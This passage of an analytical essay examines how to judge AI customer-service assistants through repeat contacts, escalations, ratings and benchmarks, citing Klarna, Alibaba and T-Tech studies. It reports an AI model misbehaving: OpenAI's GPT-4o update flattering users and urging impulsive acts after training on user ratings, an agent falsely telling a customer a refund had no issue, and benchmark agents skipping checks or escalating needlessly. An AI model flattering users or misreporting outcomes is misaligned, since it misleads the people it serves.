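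The figure has also stayed the same for a suspiciously long time. Klarna first reported it in February 2024, when the chatbot had been running for about a month. In May 2025 a spokesperson told CX Dive, a trade publication, that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since launch. Either the improvement had stayed at 25% for over a year, or Klarna was repeating its first result.

That same month, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said customers should always be able to reach a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, later told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and a chatbot that could not handle complicated questions. These complaints don't contradict the 25%. Most of Klarna's questions are simple and repetitive, according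 to Leggett, so a chatbot could improve the average while poorly serving people with unusual problems.

Other users were content with the chatbot as a first step. One wrote on X that it was "basically a filter to get to customer support", and meant this partly as praise. He said it recited Klarna's documents exactly, did not make things up and passed him to a person quickly (Fortune, 2025). Each of his handovers would lower Klarna's containment rate.

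Siemiatkowski disputes the common news account that Klarna has abandoned AI for people. According to OODA Loop, he said the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million "errands" a month. It handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, but the two figures aren't directly comparable if one errand can take several chats. The number of chats per errand would be a useful sign of how often customers had to come back.

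By November 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. The company said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Despite the claimed savings, its quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen by 19% in a year, from $42 million to $50 million. The number of active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user had fallen by about a tenth.

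Siemiatkowski now describes a two-tier service in which the assistant answers easy questions and human help becomes a "VIP experience", provided partly by agents whom Klarna recruits from among its customers. In February 2026, CX Foundation (2026) quoted him as saying that Klarna had "focused too much on cost" and that everyone who wants human contact should get it. The highlights of Klarna's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) cover spending, merchants and profit but give no figure for repeat contacts. If Klarna made access to human agents depend on how valuable a customer is, its escalation rate would partly reflect that policy and be an even poorer guide to how well the assistant works.

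### Alibaba's autonomous agent

Alibaba tested an autonomous customer service agent in a randomised experiment and counted the customers who came back. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats handled by 647 customer service workers on Taobao, the company's main shopping site, in August 2024.

Alibaba's agent, built on a large language model, could look up an order, ask the customer questions and carry out a standard solution. Alibaba let it take only standardised problems, which it called AI-eligible and which made up 5.8% of the chats. A human supervised each of these chats and could take over at any point. Two programs also monitored the conversation, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and either could trigger a handover.

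For the first two weeks of August, people handled every chat. Alibaba then gave the agent to 302 randomly chosen workers for 17 days, while the other 345 worked without it. The workers with the agent supervised its chats and handled the rest of their work themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two periods, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups.

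The measures were the length of each chat, the customer's rating from one to five, and repeat contacts within seven days. In the whole sample, 43% of chats were followed by a repeat contact. Human staff had handled more than 98% of those chats, so repeat contacts were already common in the service the AI agent was joining.

In AI-eligible chats, average ratings fell by 0.412 points for workers who had the agent, compared with those who did not. The chats also became about 15% shorter. Wang and colleagues give 16.8%, but that is a coefficient from a model of log chat length, which converts to about 15%. They found no statistically significant change in repeat contacts.

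Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in repeat contacts when they grouped the data by day, but their estimate was a rise of 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points either way. When they grouped the data by hour, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. They describe the effect on repeat contacts as limited. A more cautious reading is that the agent probably led slightly more customers to make contact again, and that the daily figures were too imprecise to show it.

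An operator can gain from an assistant even if it makes slightly more customers contact the operator again. The average chat in the study lasted 462 seconds, so a 15% cut in chat time saves about 20 hours per 1,000 chats, while 25 extra repeat contacts add about three. These figures only roughly indicate staff time, because workers typically had three chats open at once.

The workers' other customers seem to have benefited. Among workers who had the agent, ratings rose by 0.091 points in chats that it could not take. Those workers switched away from these chats less often, perhaps because the agent had taken some of their load. Such chats were 16 times as common as AI-eligible ones, so their small gain outweighed the larger loss, and the average rating across all chats did not change significantly. A manager who looked only at that average would have missed the drop in the agent's own chats.

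### What happened after each kind of handover

Wang and colleagues then looked more closely at 11,069 chats that the agent had started. The agent finished 35% without help, which was its containment rate. In 44%, a program detected a request that the agent could not handle and triggered a technical handover. In 9%, a program detected frustration and triggered an emotional handover. Supervisors stepped in on their own judgement in the remaining 12%.

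The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish, with chat lengths converted as before.

| What happened | Chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 4,879 | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional handover | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
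| No handover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

Customers in technical handovers were no more likely to return than those who had dealt with a person throughout, and they gave similar ratings. An operator that treated every escalation as a failure would still count these handovers as its biggest problem, because they were by far the most common kind. These customers did lose time, roughly a minute and a half each at the average chat length, which better sorting at the start could have saved by sending them straight to a worker.

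Emotional handovers went much worse. About six more customers per 100 came back within a week than after comparable chats with a worker, and the first chat lasted 50% longer. Emotional handovers made up fewer than one in ten of the agent's chats, so an overall escalation rate would largely hide them.

Customers whose chats were contained did not return more often than those served by people, so there is no sign here of the hidden failures in the example of assistant A. But they rated the service almost a whole point lower. Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the agent communicated, because it seems to have solved as many problems as people did. Matching people is a modest standard, however. If the overall repeat rate of 43% also applied to the contained chats, about 1,700 of the 3,874 customers would have returned within a week, though the operator's logs would show all their chats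 as contained.

### Does an earlier handover help?

The researchers attribute much of the difference between handovers to timing. Emotional handovers tended to come late in a chat, after the customer's messages had become strongly negative. Technical handovers and supervisors' own interventions came much earlier, when staff had less anger to calm.

In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. After the customer objected, a worker found that the refund had left out a service fee and returned the rest of the money. The customer thanked the worker. If the agent had kept insisting that nothing was wrong, the customer might have reached the worker much angrier and with the same problem.

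Workers also seem to have tried less hard after emotional handovers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10 after technical handovers, and replied slightly more slowly. An AI system used to assess the transcripts rated workers as proactive, for instance because they explained something or followed up unasked, in 44% of emotional handovers and about 58% of technical ones. It found no difference in empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when they think a conversation is beyond saving. Angry customers may also leave sooner, which would give workers less to reply to.

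The case for acting early is plausible, but this part of the study cannot prove it. Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent but did not randomise handovers. For the comparisons in the table, the researchers paired each of the agent's chats with one from a worker without the agent. Although they matched the pairs on the type of problem, the worker's record, how upset the customer seemed in the first message, and several other characteristics, they had sorted the agent's chats by what happened later.

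Some of the six-point rise could come from customers whom nobody would have satisfied. Suppose two equally calm customers request refunds that the rules do not allow, one asking the agent and the other a worker. The first gets angry, and the chat goes into the emotional group. The second may get just as angry, but the researchers had no reason to pair those two. They may instead have paired the first customer with someone who asked just as calmly, received a refund and left happy.

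The same problem could make the other groups look better than they were. Supervisors may have stepped into chats they could see how to fix, and the chats that needed no handover were probably the easiest. Another reason for caution is that the four estimates, weighted by group size, average out to almost no change in repeat contacts, while the randomised comparison showed a rise of 2.3 points. Both could be right, given their margins of error, but the randomised figure is more reliable. Alibaba could test timing directly by randomly varying how much frustration its program must detect before it calls a worker.

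### When handovers rise and complaints fall

A rising number of handovers can be hard to interpret. An earlier study of a call centre helps to explain why, because it found more complaints from some callers but fewer overall. *Effects of Voice-Based AI in Customer Service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examined a large telecommunications company that replaced its phone menus with a voice-based AI system, which let callers say what they wanted instead of pressing numbers. The researchers treated the change as a natural experiment, comparing outcomes around an event they did not control.

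Calls became longer and complaints fell. For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced callers. For complex ones, they fell as callers got used to the system. The researchers had expected more people to ask for staff, since speaking to the system presumably made this easier, but they found no significant increase in their first analysis. In a fuller analysis three years later, they found that demand for human service rose temporarily, while the fall in complaints lasted.

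For a while, then, the escalation rate rose while the number of complaints fell. A manager who judged the new system by escalations in its first weeks might have switched it off. Perhaps the old menus had stopped some callers from reaching the person they needed. If PayPal's assistant had connected Pollick to a member of staff, its escalation rate would have gone up too.

But some of the extra handovers resulted from failures. When the system misheard callers, both demand for staff and complaints increased. An operator could identify these handovers by checking what happened just before each request for a person. A caller who asks for staff straight away may prefer them, but one who asks after the system has misheard the same sentence three times is responding to a failure.

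Complaints are an imperfect check because many people who have a bad experience never complain. The study also compared the AI system with phone menus, not with human staff, and callers who had used menus for years may have been easy to please.

### Which handovers are failures?

A handover is the right action when staff can do something that the assistant cannot do, or should not do alone, and when it happens as soon as this is clear. For example, if a customer asks about a delivery and then reports a fraud, the assistant does its job by quickly passing the customer to staff, along with what the customer has already said.

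A handover can be the right response to an avoidable problem. The Taobao worker who found the missing service fee corrected the agent's mistake, so the customer's second message was failure demand and the handover was the remedy. An operator that counts only handovers may try to prevent them instead of the mistakes that cause them. Managers' rules can also create avoidable handovers, for example by requiring staff to approve a change of address that the assistant could safely make.

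A handover fails if it comes too late, loses the chat history or leads to someone who cannot help. A user who reaches a person only on the fifth request has still had a bad experience.

To separate these cases, an operator needs to record why each handover happened, how far into the chat it came, and whether the customer made contact again through any channel. It should then compare the repeat rates of contained and handed-over chats about the same type of problem. The assistant may still be handing over the harder cases, so staff also need to read some of the chats. But if customers with a disputed charge come back more often when the assistant handles the whole chat than when it hands them over, the operator has good reason to let it hand them over sooner.

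## Do repeat contacts agree with satisfaction ratings?

Most operators already use satisfaction ratings to measure whether a chat went well. Ratings are easier to collect than repeat contacts because nobody has to link a customer's chats, calls and emails. But the two measures often move separately, so an operator can't rely on ratings alone. Some of the best evidence comes from Alibaba, which recorded both measures in two experiments with AI in customer service.

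### Alibaba's drafting assistant

In early 2024, months before it tested its autonomous agent, Alibaba tried a tool that drafted replies for human workers. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed about 2.56 million chats handled by 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job. Customers asked about returns, refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees.

At the start of a chat, the assistant drafted a message suggesting what the customer's problem was and what the worker could do about it. It might identify a delayed exchange and propose speeding it up. Only the worker saw the draft, which they could send with one click, edit or ignore. For four weeks from 23 January, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen workers, while the other 3,045 worked without it. Ni and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the previous four weeks.

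The table gives the effect of having access to the drafts and the estimated effect of using them in every chat. The times are converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Measure | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | 8% shorter | 28% shorter |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | 1% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Average rating, out of five | 3.46 | Up 0.042 | Up 0.184 |
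| Ratings of one or two | 35% | Down 1.2 points | Down 5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | No significant change | No significant change |

Access and use differ because workers could ignore the drafts. On an average day, workers with access used a draft in 29% of their chats, and 18% of these workers never used one. A manager deciding whether to introduce the tool needs to know the effect of access, since access is all a manager can provide. The effect of use matters more to someone who wants to know whether the drafts themselves help.

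Ni and colleagues estimated the effect of using a draft by dividing the effect of access on ratings by the extra use that access caused. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points and use by 22.8 percentage points, so the estimated effect of using a draft was 0.184 points. Directly comparing chats with and without drafts would give the wrong answer, because workers with lower ratings used the drafts more. The method assumes that access makes no difference to workers who never use the drafts, and Ni and colleagues found no significant change in those workers' results.

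The rise in ratings was real but small. Ratings at Alibaba are so spread out that most must be one or five stars, so the increase of 0.042 is roughly equivalent to one rater in a hundred switching from one star to five. The estimated effect of access on repeat contacts was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the drafts cannot have prevented many customers from coming back.

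### The best-rated workers did worse

The averages hide large differences between workers. Ni and colleagues sorted them into five groups by their ratings before the experiment. In the lowest-rated group, access raised ratings by 0.81 points and left repeat contacts about the same. But in the highest-rated group, the two measures agreed, and both showed worse service. Ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

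Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted how the top workers handled several customers at once. After the opening of a chat, top workers who used the drafts spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which would make sense if customers felt the worker had left before the matter was finished. The top workers did not seem to trust bad drafts too readily. They used drafts in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% in the lowest group, and were more sceptical of them in a survey.

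The estimated changes in ratings are large enough to call for caution. Full use of the assistant is estimated to raise ratings by 2.1 points in the lowest group and lower them by 1.5 in the highest, on a scale where the best and worst scores are only four points apart. Workers with unusually high ratings one month tend to have more ordinary ones the next, with or without a new tool. Comparing top workers who had the assistant with top workers who did not would remove this drift, and Ni and colleagues describe their comparison that way. But the equations in the paper adjust only for daily changes common to all workers, which may not be enough. The rise in repeat contacts is less open to this objection because the researchers did not sort workers by repeat contacts, but it is a small effect in one group out of five.

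### Manner, speed and resolution

The autonomous agent that Alibaba tested that August instead lowered ratings by about 0.4 points in the chats it could take. Yet repeat contacts did not change significantly in either experiment.

A likely explanation is that neither tool changed Alibaba's standard procedures, which specify what a customer with a given problem can be offered. If those procedures do not allow a refund, a faster and friendlier reply will not produce one. The tools could change how quickly the customer got an answer and how it was worded, and this seems to have affected ratings. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute the autonomous agent's low ratings to its manner.

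Ratings also come too early to capture some failures. A customer usually gives a rating when the chat ends, before finding out whether a promised refund will arrive. Moffatt might well have given Air Canada's chatbot five stars for its clear answer about bereavement fares, and changed his mind only when the airline refused to pay. Conversely, a customer correctly told that a warranty has expired may leave one star and never write again.

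Repeat contacts are a better measure of whether the problem was solved than of how the conversation felt, and the reverse is true of ratings. But each is affected by both. Customers who get what they need tend to be happier with the conversation, and customers who feel brushed off may try again, hoping to reach someone more helpful.

### Who leaves a rating?

At Alibaba, customers rated only about 15% of chats in the drafting experiment and 17% in the later one. Low response matters less in such experiments if the tool does not affect who responds. Ni and colleagues found that the drafts had almost no effect on how likely customers were to leave a rating. That is reassuring, although the drafts could still have changed which kinds of customer left one.

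An operator without a comparison group has a harder problem, because its ratings can improve when its service hasn't. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 customers this month are satisfied and 200 are not. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 30% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, there will be 80 good ratings and 60 bad ones, so 43% of ratings are bad although only 20% of customers are dissatisfied. If only 20% of the dissatisfied customers leave a rating next month and nothing else changes, the share of bad ratings falls to 33%.

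Customers who leave ratings can also be happier than those who don't. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) examined 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform, of which 5.55% had a rating. Seventy per cent of those ratings were fives, and 9% were three or lower. Customers who left ratings had slightly longer conversations and sounded somewhat more positive than those who did not, so the customers missing from the ratings were probably a little less satisfied.

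### What a neutral tone can hide

Some companies try to fill this gap with sentiment analysis, in which software labels the tone of a customer's messages as positive, neutral or negative. Potteiger tested how well this works by having an AI model, GPT-5.4, label the tone of each conversation, estimate the customer's satisfaction from one to five, and note whether the customer had reported a specific problem, each in a separate reading. Potteiger then compared the tone labels and satisfaction estimates with the ratings customers had left. Potteiger's employer, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis, so it had an interest in showing that tone alone is not enough.

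The model labelled 28,276 conversations as neutral. It scored most of these customers as satisfied, but gave about one in eight a satisfaction score of three or lower. The customers' own ratings support this distinction: those the model scored as satisfied gave an average rating of 4.3, while those it scored as dissatisfied and who had reported a problem gave an average of 3.3. Of this second group, 46% gave three or lower. One customer whose messages the model labelled neutral wrote "I gave up" and rated the chat a one.

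Estimated satisfaction matched the ratings better than tone did, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.36. It found only 31% of the conversations that customers rated three or lower, about the same as tone, but it raised fewer false alarms. About half of the conversations it flagged as bad had low ratings, compared with 29% of those with a negative tone. Both methods missed many unhappy customers who stayed polite. One customer asked for a refund of a duplicate donation, sent proof and cooperated throughout. The model estimated a rating of four, but the customer gave a one and called the experience "a definite run around".

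The largest group in the study, 62% of conversations, matters most for failure demand. The model classified these customers as satisfied but reporting a problem, such as an accidental tip or trouble finding a page. Not all of these contacts were failure demand, since the label also covers people learning to use the site. But if a confusing payment page causes thousands of accidental tips, the support team can earn excellent ratings for refunding them while the page keeps causing more. In HMRC's figures, too, most callers who reached an adviser were satisfied, although most calls were failure demand.

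### Fewer errors without better ratings

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, by Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), reports a deployment in which an assistant's errors fell sharply but customers' ratings did not improve. Ratings should have risen if customers were rating the quality of the advice they got. The team built the assistant at T-Tech to answer questions about a referral programme that pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. They trained it by rewarding statements that it could support with the company's rules and the customer's records.

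In an eight-day randomised test, about half the customers got the new assistant and the rest got the existing bot, which followed 20 prepared scenarios. Professional assessors then reviewed a random sample of 747 interactions without knowing which system had produced them. They recorded an error only when at least three of five agreed on its type.

| Measure | Old bot | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
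| Interactions with a consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average rating, out of five | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Negative ratings | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Conversations rated | 10.1% | 8.8% |

Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, from 17.1% of interactions with the old bot to 1.5% with the new assistant. Irrelevant advice became slightly more common, but that change could be due to chance.

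The average rating was 0.075 stars lower with the new assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant. If each error had lowered a rating by one star, the drop in errors should have raised the average by about 0.17 stars. Customers may not have recognised the errors. Stoianov and colleagues give a made-up example in which a bonus's status updates within 96 hours under the rules, but the assistant promises the bonus itself within that time. A customer would have no reason to mark that answer down until the bonus failed to arrive.

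The people leaving ratings may also have changed. The old bot passed 37% of conversations to a human operator and the new assistant passed on 19%, so a larger share of the old bot's ratings probably came from customers who had spoken to a person. If people prefer talking to staff, that could offset some of the improvement in ratings from better answers. The lower response rate also suggests that the two groups of raters may not be comparable.

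Repeat contacts agreed more closely with the experts' verdict, but the size of the improvement depended on the return window. The new assistant's repeat-contact rate was 5.2 percentage points lower than the old bot's after 48 hours, but only 2.9 points lower after five days. Between 48 hours and five days, 10.9% of the new assistant's conversations led to a first repeat contact, compared with 8.6% of the old bot's. Some customers seem to have come back later instead of not at all. An operator that stopped counting after two days would have overestimated the improvement.

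### Calmer customers and the same survey scores

A survey can also miss a change that shows in customers' behaviour. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. Like Alibaba's drafting tool, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and the researchers compared agents' results before and after they got it with those of colleagues who did not yet have it. Managers chose which agents got it first, so the rollout was not randomised, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

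Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, mainly because they worked faster and handled more chats at once. The share of chats they resolved rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant. Customer satisfaction did not change noticeably either. The company measured it by asking randomly chosen customers whether they would recommend the agent, then subtracting the percentage who would not from the percentage who would. The average score was already 80.

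Yet customers' messages in the chats became markedly more positive, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%, from about six in every 100 chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these requests as a sign that customers doubt an agent's competence or authority. They had no data on how many customers reached a manager or how many came back with the same problem.

The fall in requests for a manager is probably good news, since the share of chats resolved did not drop. A survey with high scores can miss this kind of improvement, because the average may hardly change when 1.5 fewer customers in every 100 become frustrated enough to ask for one. The rise in positive messages is weaker evidence of improvement, because many polite customers in Potteiger's study turned out to be unhappy.

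As at Alibaba, the assistant helped weaker agents most. Among the most skilled agents, the share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's proposed replies may have distracted these agents or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. They found no strong sign that top agents were simply returning to normal after a good spell, which makes the similar finding at Alibaba more believable.

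### OpenAI's flattering model

Ratings can do more harm when a developer uses them to train a model as well as to judge it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

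OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thought the new score and several other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, so the new score may not have been the main cause.

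Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. Its standard test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

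Repeat contacts would probably not have caught the problem either. If ChatGPT has just praised a plan someone made in anger, that person has no reason to complain. They may well return for more encouragement, and since ChatGPT is general-purpose, that visit would look like ordinary use. OpenAI also looked at usage patterns in its trial, and a model that flatters people could do well on those. The people who noticed something wrong before the release had spent time talking to the model and had a clear idea of how it should behave.

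### What ratings record that repeat contacts miss

Ratings are still useful because a customer can get a problem solved at the first attempt and yet be treated badly. Suppose an assistant makes a woman explain three times that her husband has died before it closes his account. She has no reason to contact the company again, so the conversation would count as a success if the company looked only at repeat contacts, but she could report the bad treatment in a rating.

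Ratings can also reflect how much work the customer had to do. When Alibaba's workers used the drafts, customers wrote shorter messages and sent about 11% fewer pictures, such as photos of a damaged item. Ni and colleagues interpret this as workers taking on more of the effort. Customers were just as likely to come back afterwards, but they rated the chats more highly, perhaps partly because the chats took less effort. An operator that looked only at repeat contacts would have concluded that the drafts didn't help customers.

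Another reason to ask customers directly is that repeat contacts can miss distrust. A customer who doubts an assistant's answer may check it with a friend or take their business elsewhere instead of contacting the company again. Some customers may have given Alibaba's autonomous agent lower ratings because they were unsure whether to believe its answers. The ratings cannot confirm this, because a single score does not distinguish distrust from dislike of a cold tone or an unwelcome answer.

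An operator could learn more by asking a random sample of customers specific questions, such as whether the problem was solved, how much effort it took and whether they felt respected. Asking a week later would give promised refunds time to arrive, though fewer people might respond. The operator could then check each answer against the customer's later contacts. If many customers who gave five stars came back about the same problem, the assistant may be pleasant but ineffective. Low scores from customers who never returned would need a closer look, because some of those customers got a correct but disappointing answer and others gave up.

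## Do benchmark scores predict whether users will need more help?

An operator can collect ratings and count repeat contacts only after an assistant has dealt with real customers and failed some of them, but it can run a benchmark on any number of models before release. If the scores predicted failure demand, the operator could pick the assistant that would leave the fewest people needing more help. The two are probably connected, since a model that gets refunds wrong in a test is likely to get them wrong for customers too. But benchmarks pass many conversations that leave the user without something they asked for, and fail others over steps that no customer would notice.

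### Mei Davis and the water bottle

Many customer service benchmarks use a design from *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. In one task, a language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The model's instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief. The assistant cannot see these instructions and has to learn what she wants by talking to her. It has the shop's policy on what it may do and tools for looking up and changing orders.

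When the simulated customer ends the chat, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. The assistant passes if it returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and told the customer both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. It gets no partial credit for meeting only some of these conditions, and the rest of the conversation doesn't affect the score.

This check is quick and objective, but it misses a lot. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant could pass even if it made the return without asking the customer to confirm. It could also pass after promising the refund by tomorrow when the money takes ten days, as long as both amounts appeared in the chat. A real customer might well write again on the third day, but the benchmark can't capture that because its simulation ends with the chat.

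### Why one success is not enough

Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of handling a certain request correctly. The chance that it does so for eight customers in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 43%. Yao and colleagues call this measure pass^k, the chance that all of k tries at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

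$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if eight of ten runs of a task succeed, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes. The score is 80% for a single try but 62% if two tries must both succeed.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shopping tasks on one try and about 25% on all eight tries. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, it would have solved only 2% on all eight. So the model must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never.

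This pattern affects failure demand, and a high pass^k can be misleading about it. In the invented example below, two assistants each solve 80% of problems on the first try. The erratic one has an 80% chance of solving any problem on each try. The consistent one always solves the same 80% of problems and never solves the rest. Each assistant has 1,000 customers, who try up to three times.

| | Erratic assistant | Consistent assistant |
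|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first try | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of eight successes in a row | 17% | 80% |
| Repeat contacts | 240 | 400 |
| Customers still without a solution | 8 | 200 |

The consistent assistant looks far more reliable over eight tries, yet it produces more repeat contacts because customers whose problems it fails to solve gain nothing by asking again. It may still be the better choice, since an operator can identify the problems it never solves and send them straight to staff. The example also assumes that customers recognise a wrong answer. An operator needs the single-try score to estimate how many people will need more help, and repeated trials to learn whether asking again will solve their problems.

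### From shopping to banking

The newer tests in this family are harder or closer to real service. *τ-Voice* covers 278 tasks in which the customer speaks instead of typing. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text, while voice agents completed only 31% to 51%, even with clear audio. A tax office choosing a phone agent could therefore learn little from its underlying model's text score.

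The banking test requires an assistant to search about 700 linked documents and then update accounts correctly. In *τ-Knowledge* (March 2026), Shi, Zytek and colleagues reported that even the best models solved only about 25.5% of these tasks on one try, and that reliability fell sharply over repeated trials. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which used the same test, reported that the best models solved only about 40% when given the necessary documents at the start. Having the right documents removed about a fifth of the failures, and the rest must have come mainly from misapplying the rules or mishandling the conversation.

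Scores have since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by a company that tests AI models, puts Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. The test consists of difficult cases and most people ask a bank easier things, so these scores don't mean that half of a bank's customers would leave without help.

An agent can also score high because it had access to the answers. In December 2025, Princeton University withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the examples supplied to the agent included tasks from the test. Customers may also have different experiences with two models that have similar scores. Sierra found that some models took nine times as long as others to reach about the same accuracy, and that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent.

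Models are also inconsistent on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average was 85.8% when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

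Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so these figures would be too pessimistic for easy questions in general. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, and Alibaba's customers often send photos of damaged goods. A shop that tests its assistant once on each of a few sample photos could easily miss such errors.

### A correct result and an unmet need

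The test measures whether Mei Davis got the particular outcome she wanted. *PersonaChatBench*, published in October 2026, also examines how the assistant treated the person asking. It gives the same task to several simulated users, each with a private card describing their manner and needs. For instance, one programmer wants detailed reasoning, and another wants a worked example in plain language. The benchmark tests 20 current models on 806 tasks in six areas, including health, coding and customer service.

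The assistant doesn't see the card, so it learns of a need only if the user mentions it. A second AI model then judges each need that the user expressed and the assistant had a chance to address. A satisfied need earns one point, a partly satisfied need half a point, and an unmet need nothing. The conversation's score is the average, so one satisfied need and one partly satisfied need produce a score of 75%.

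Among coding conversations with a needs score, 4,594 ended with a program that passed every test. In 2,014 of these (43.8%), the assistant left at least one scored need partly or wholly unmet. One model wrote a working program and a worked example with the right answer, but wrongly explained the step the user had asked about. A user who relied on that explanation might break the program when changing it.

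The 43.8% is not an estimate for programmers in general. Of the 100 tasks the researchers picked from 200, they chose 46 because two models had already passed the tests while missing a need. Fewer than half of the planned conversations with these users got a needs score. The unmet needs also vary in importance. With users who like to learn from examples, assistants most often failed to acknowledge the user's difficulty, and almost as often failed to give a concrete walkthrough. Someone who still wants the walkthrough will probably ask again, but few people would write back just because the assistant hadn't acknowledged their difficulty.

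The customer service results are more useful here. They come from 132 written cases in which the assistant must follow a company's policy. The table covers 9,683 conversations with 14 of the models. A critical need is the main request on the customer's card, such as an explanation of the rule behind a decision.

| | Critical needs met | Critical needs not fully met |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 3,912 | 2,720 |
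| Task not completed | 1,407 | 1,644 |

Assistants left a critical need unmet in 41% of completed tasks, compared with 54% of uncompleted ones. A manager who looked only at completion would have overlooked more than 2,700 customers who did not get what they asked for.

Customers who doubted their own memory fared worst. They asked the assistant to check a fact against their record, but it often accepted their correction without checking. Assistants met this need in 86% of scored conversations when company policy required the check anyway, but in only 26% when it didn't. A customer who is still unsure whether an order went to an old address has a good reason to contact the company again.

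The benchmark also detected needless escalations. In one case, the assistant had to restore a service that the company had removed by mistake. Seventeen of the 20 models restored it correctly but then transferred the customer, who wanted to know why it had been removed, to a manager. The other three told the customer that the removal was an error, as the record already showed, and closed the case. The transfers to a manager might look reasonable in a company's own logs. The benchmark could class them as failures because its designers had decided in advance how the case should end.

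Other failures would hardly have mattered to a customer. Many models reached the right decision but skipped a required check, usually of the customer's membership level. An operator may have good reasons to require the check, but skipping it would not make a customer call back. This was the most common kind of failure for ten of the 14 models, so a low task score can overstate how many customers would need more help.

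### Needs that the user never mentions

*PersonaChatBench* scores assistants only on needs that the user expresses. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes what a user would reasonably expect without asking. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would want advice on preparing for the cold. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip, which AI agents carry out on the live web. It is especially useful for general-purpose assistants, where a count of returning users reveals little.

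At least three people agreed on what a good result for each task must contain, and an AI judge scored each part of the work from one to five. To pass, an agent needed an overall score of 85% and at least a three on every part. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, passing 54.55% of the tasks. Across all 23 combinations of model and software, the pass rate was 32%.

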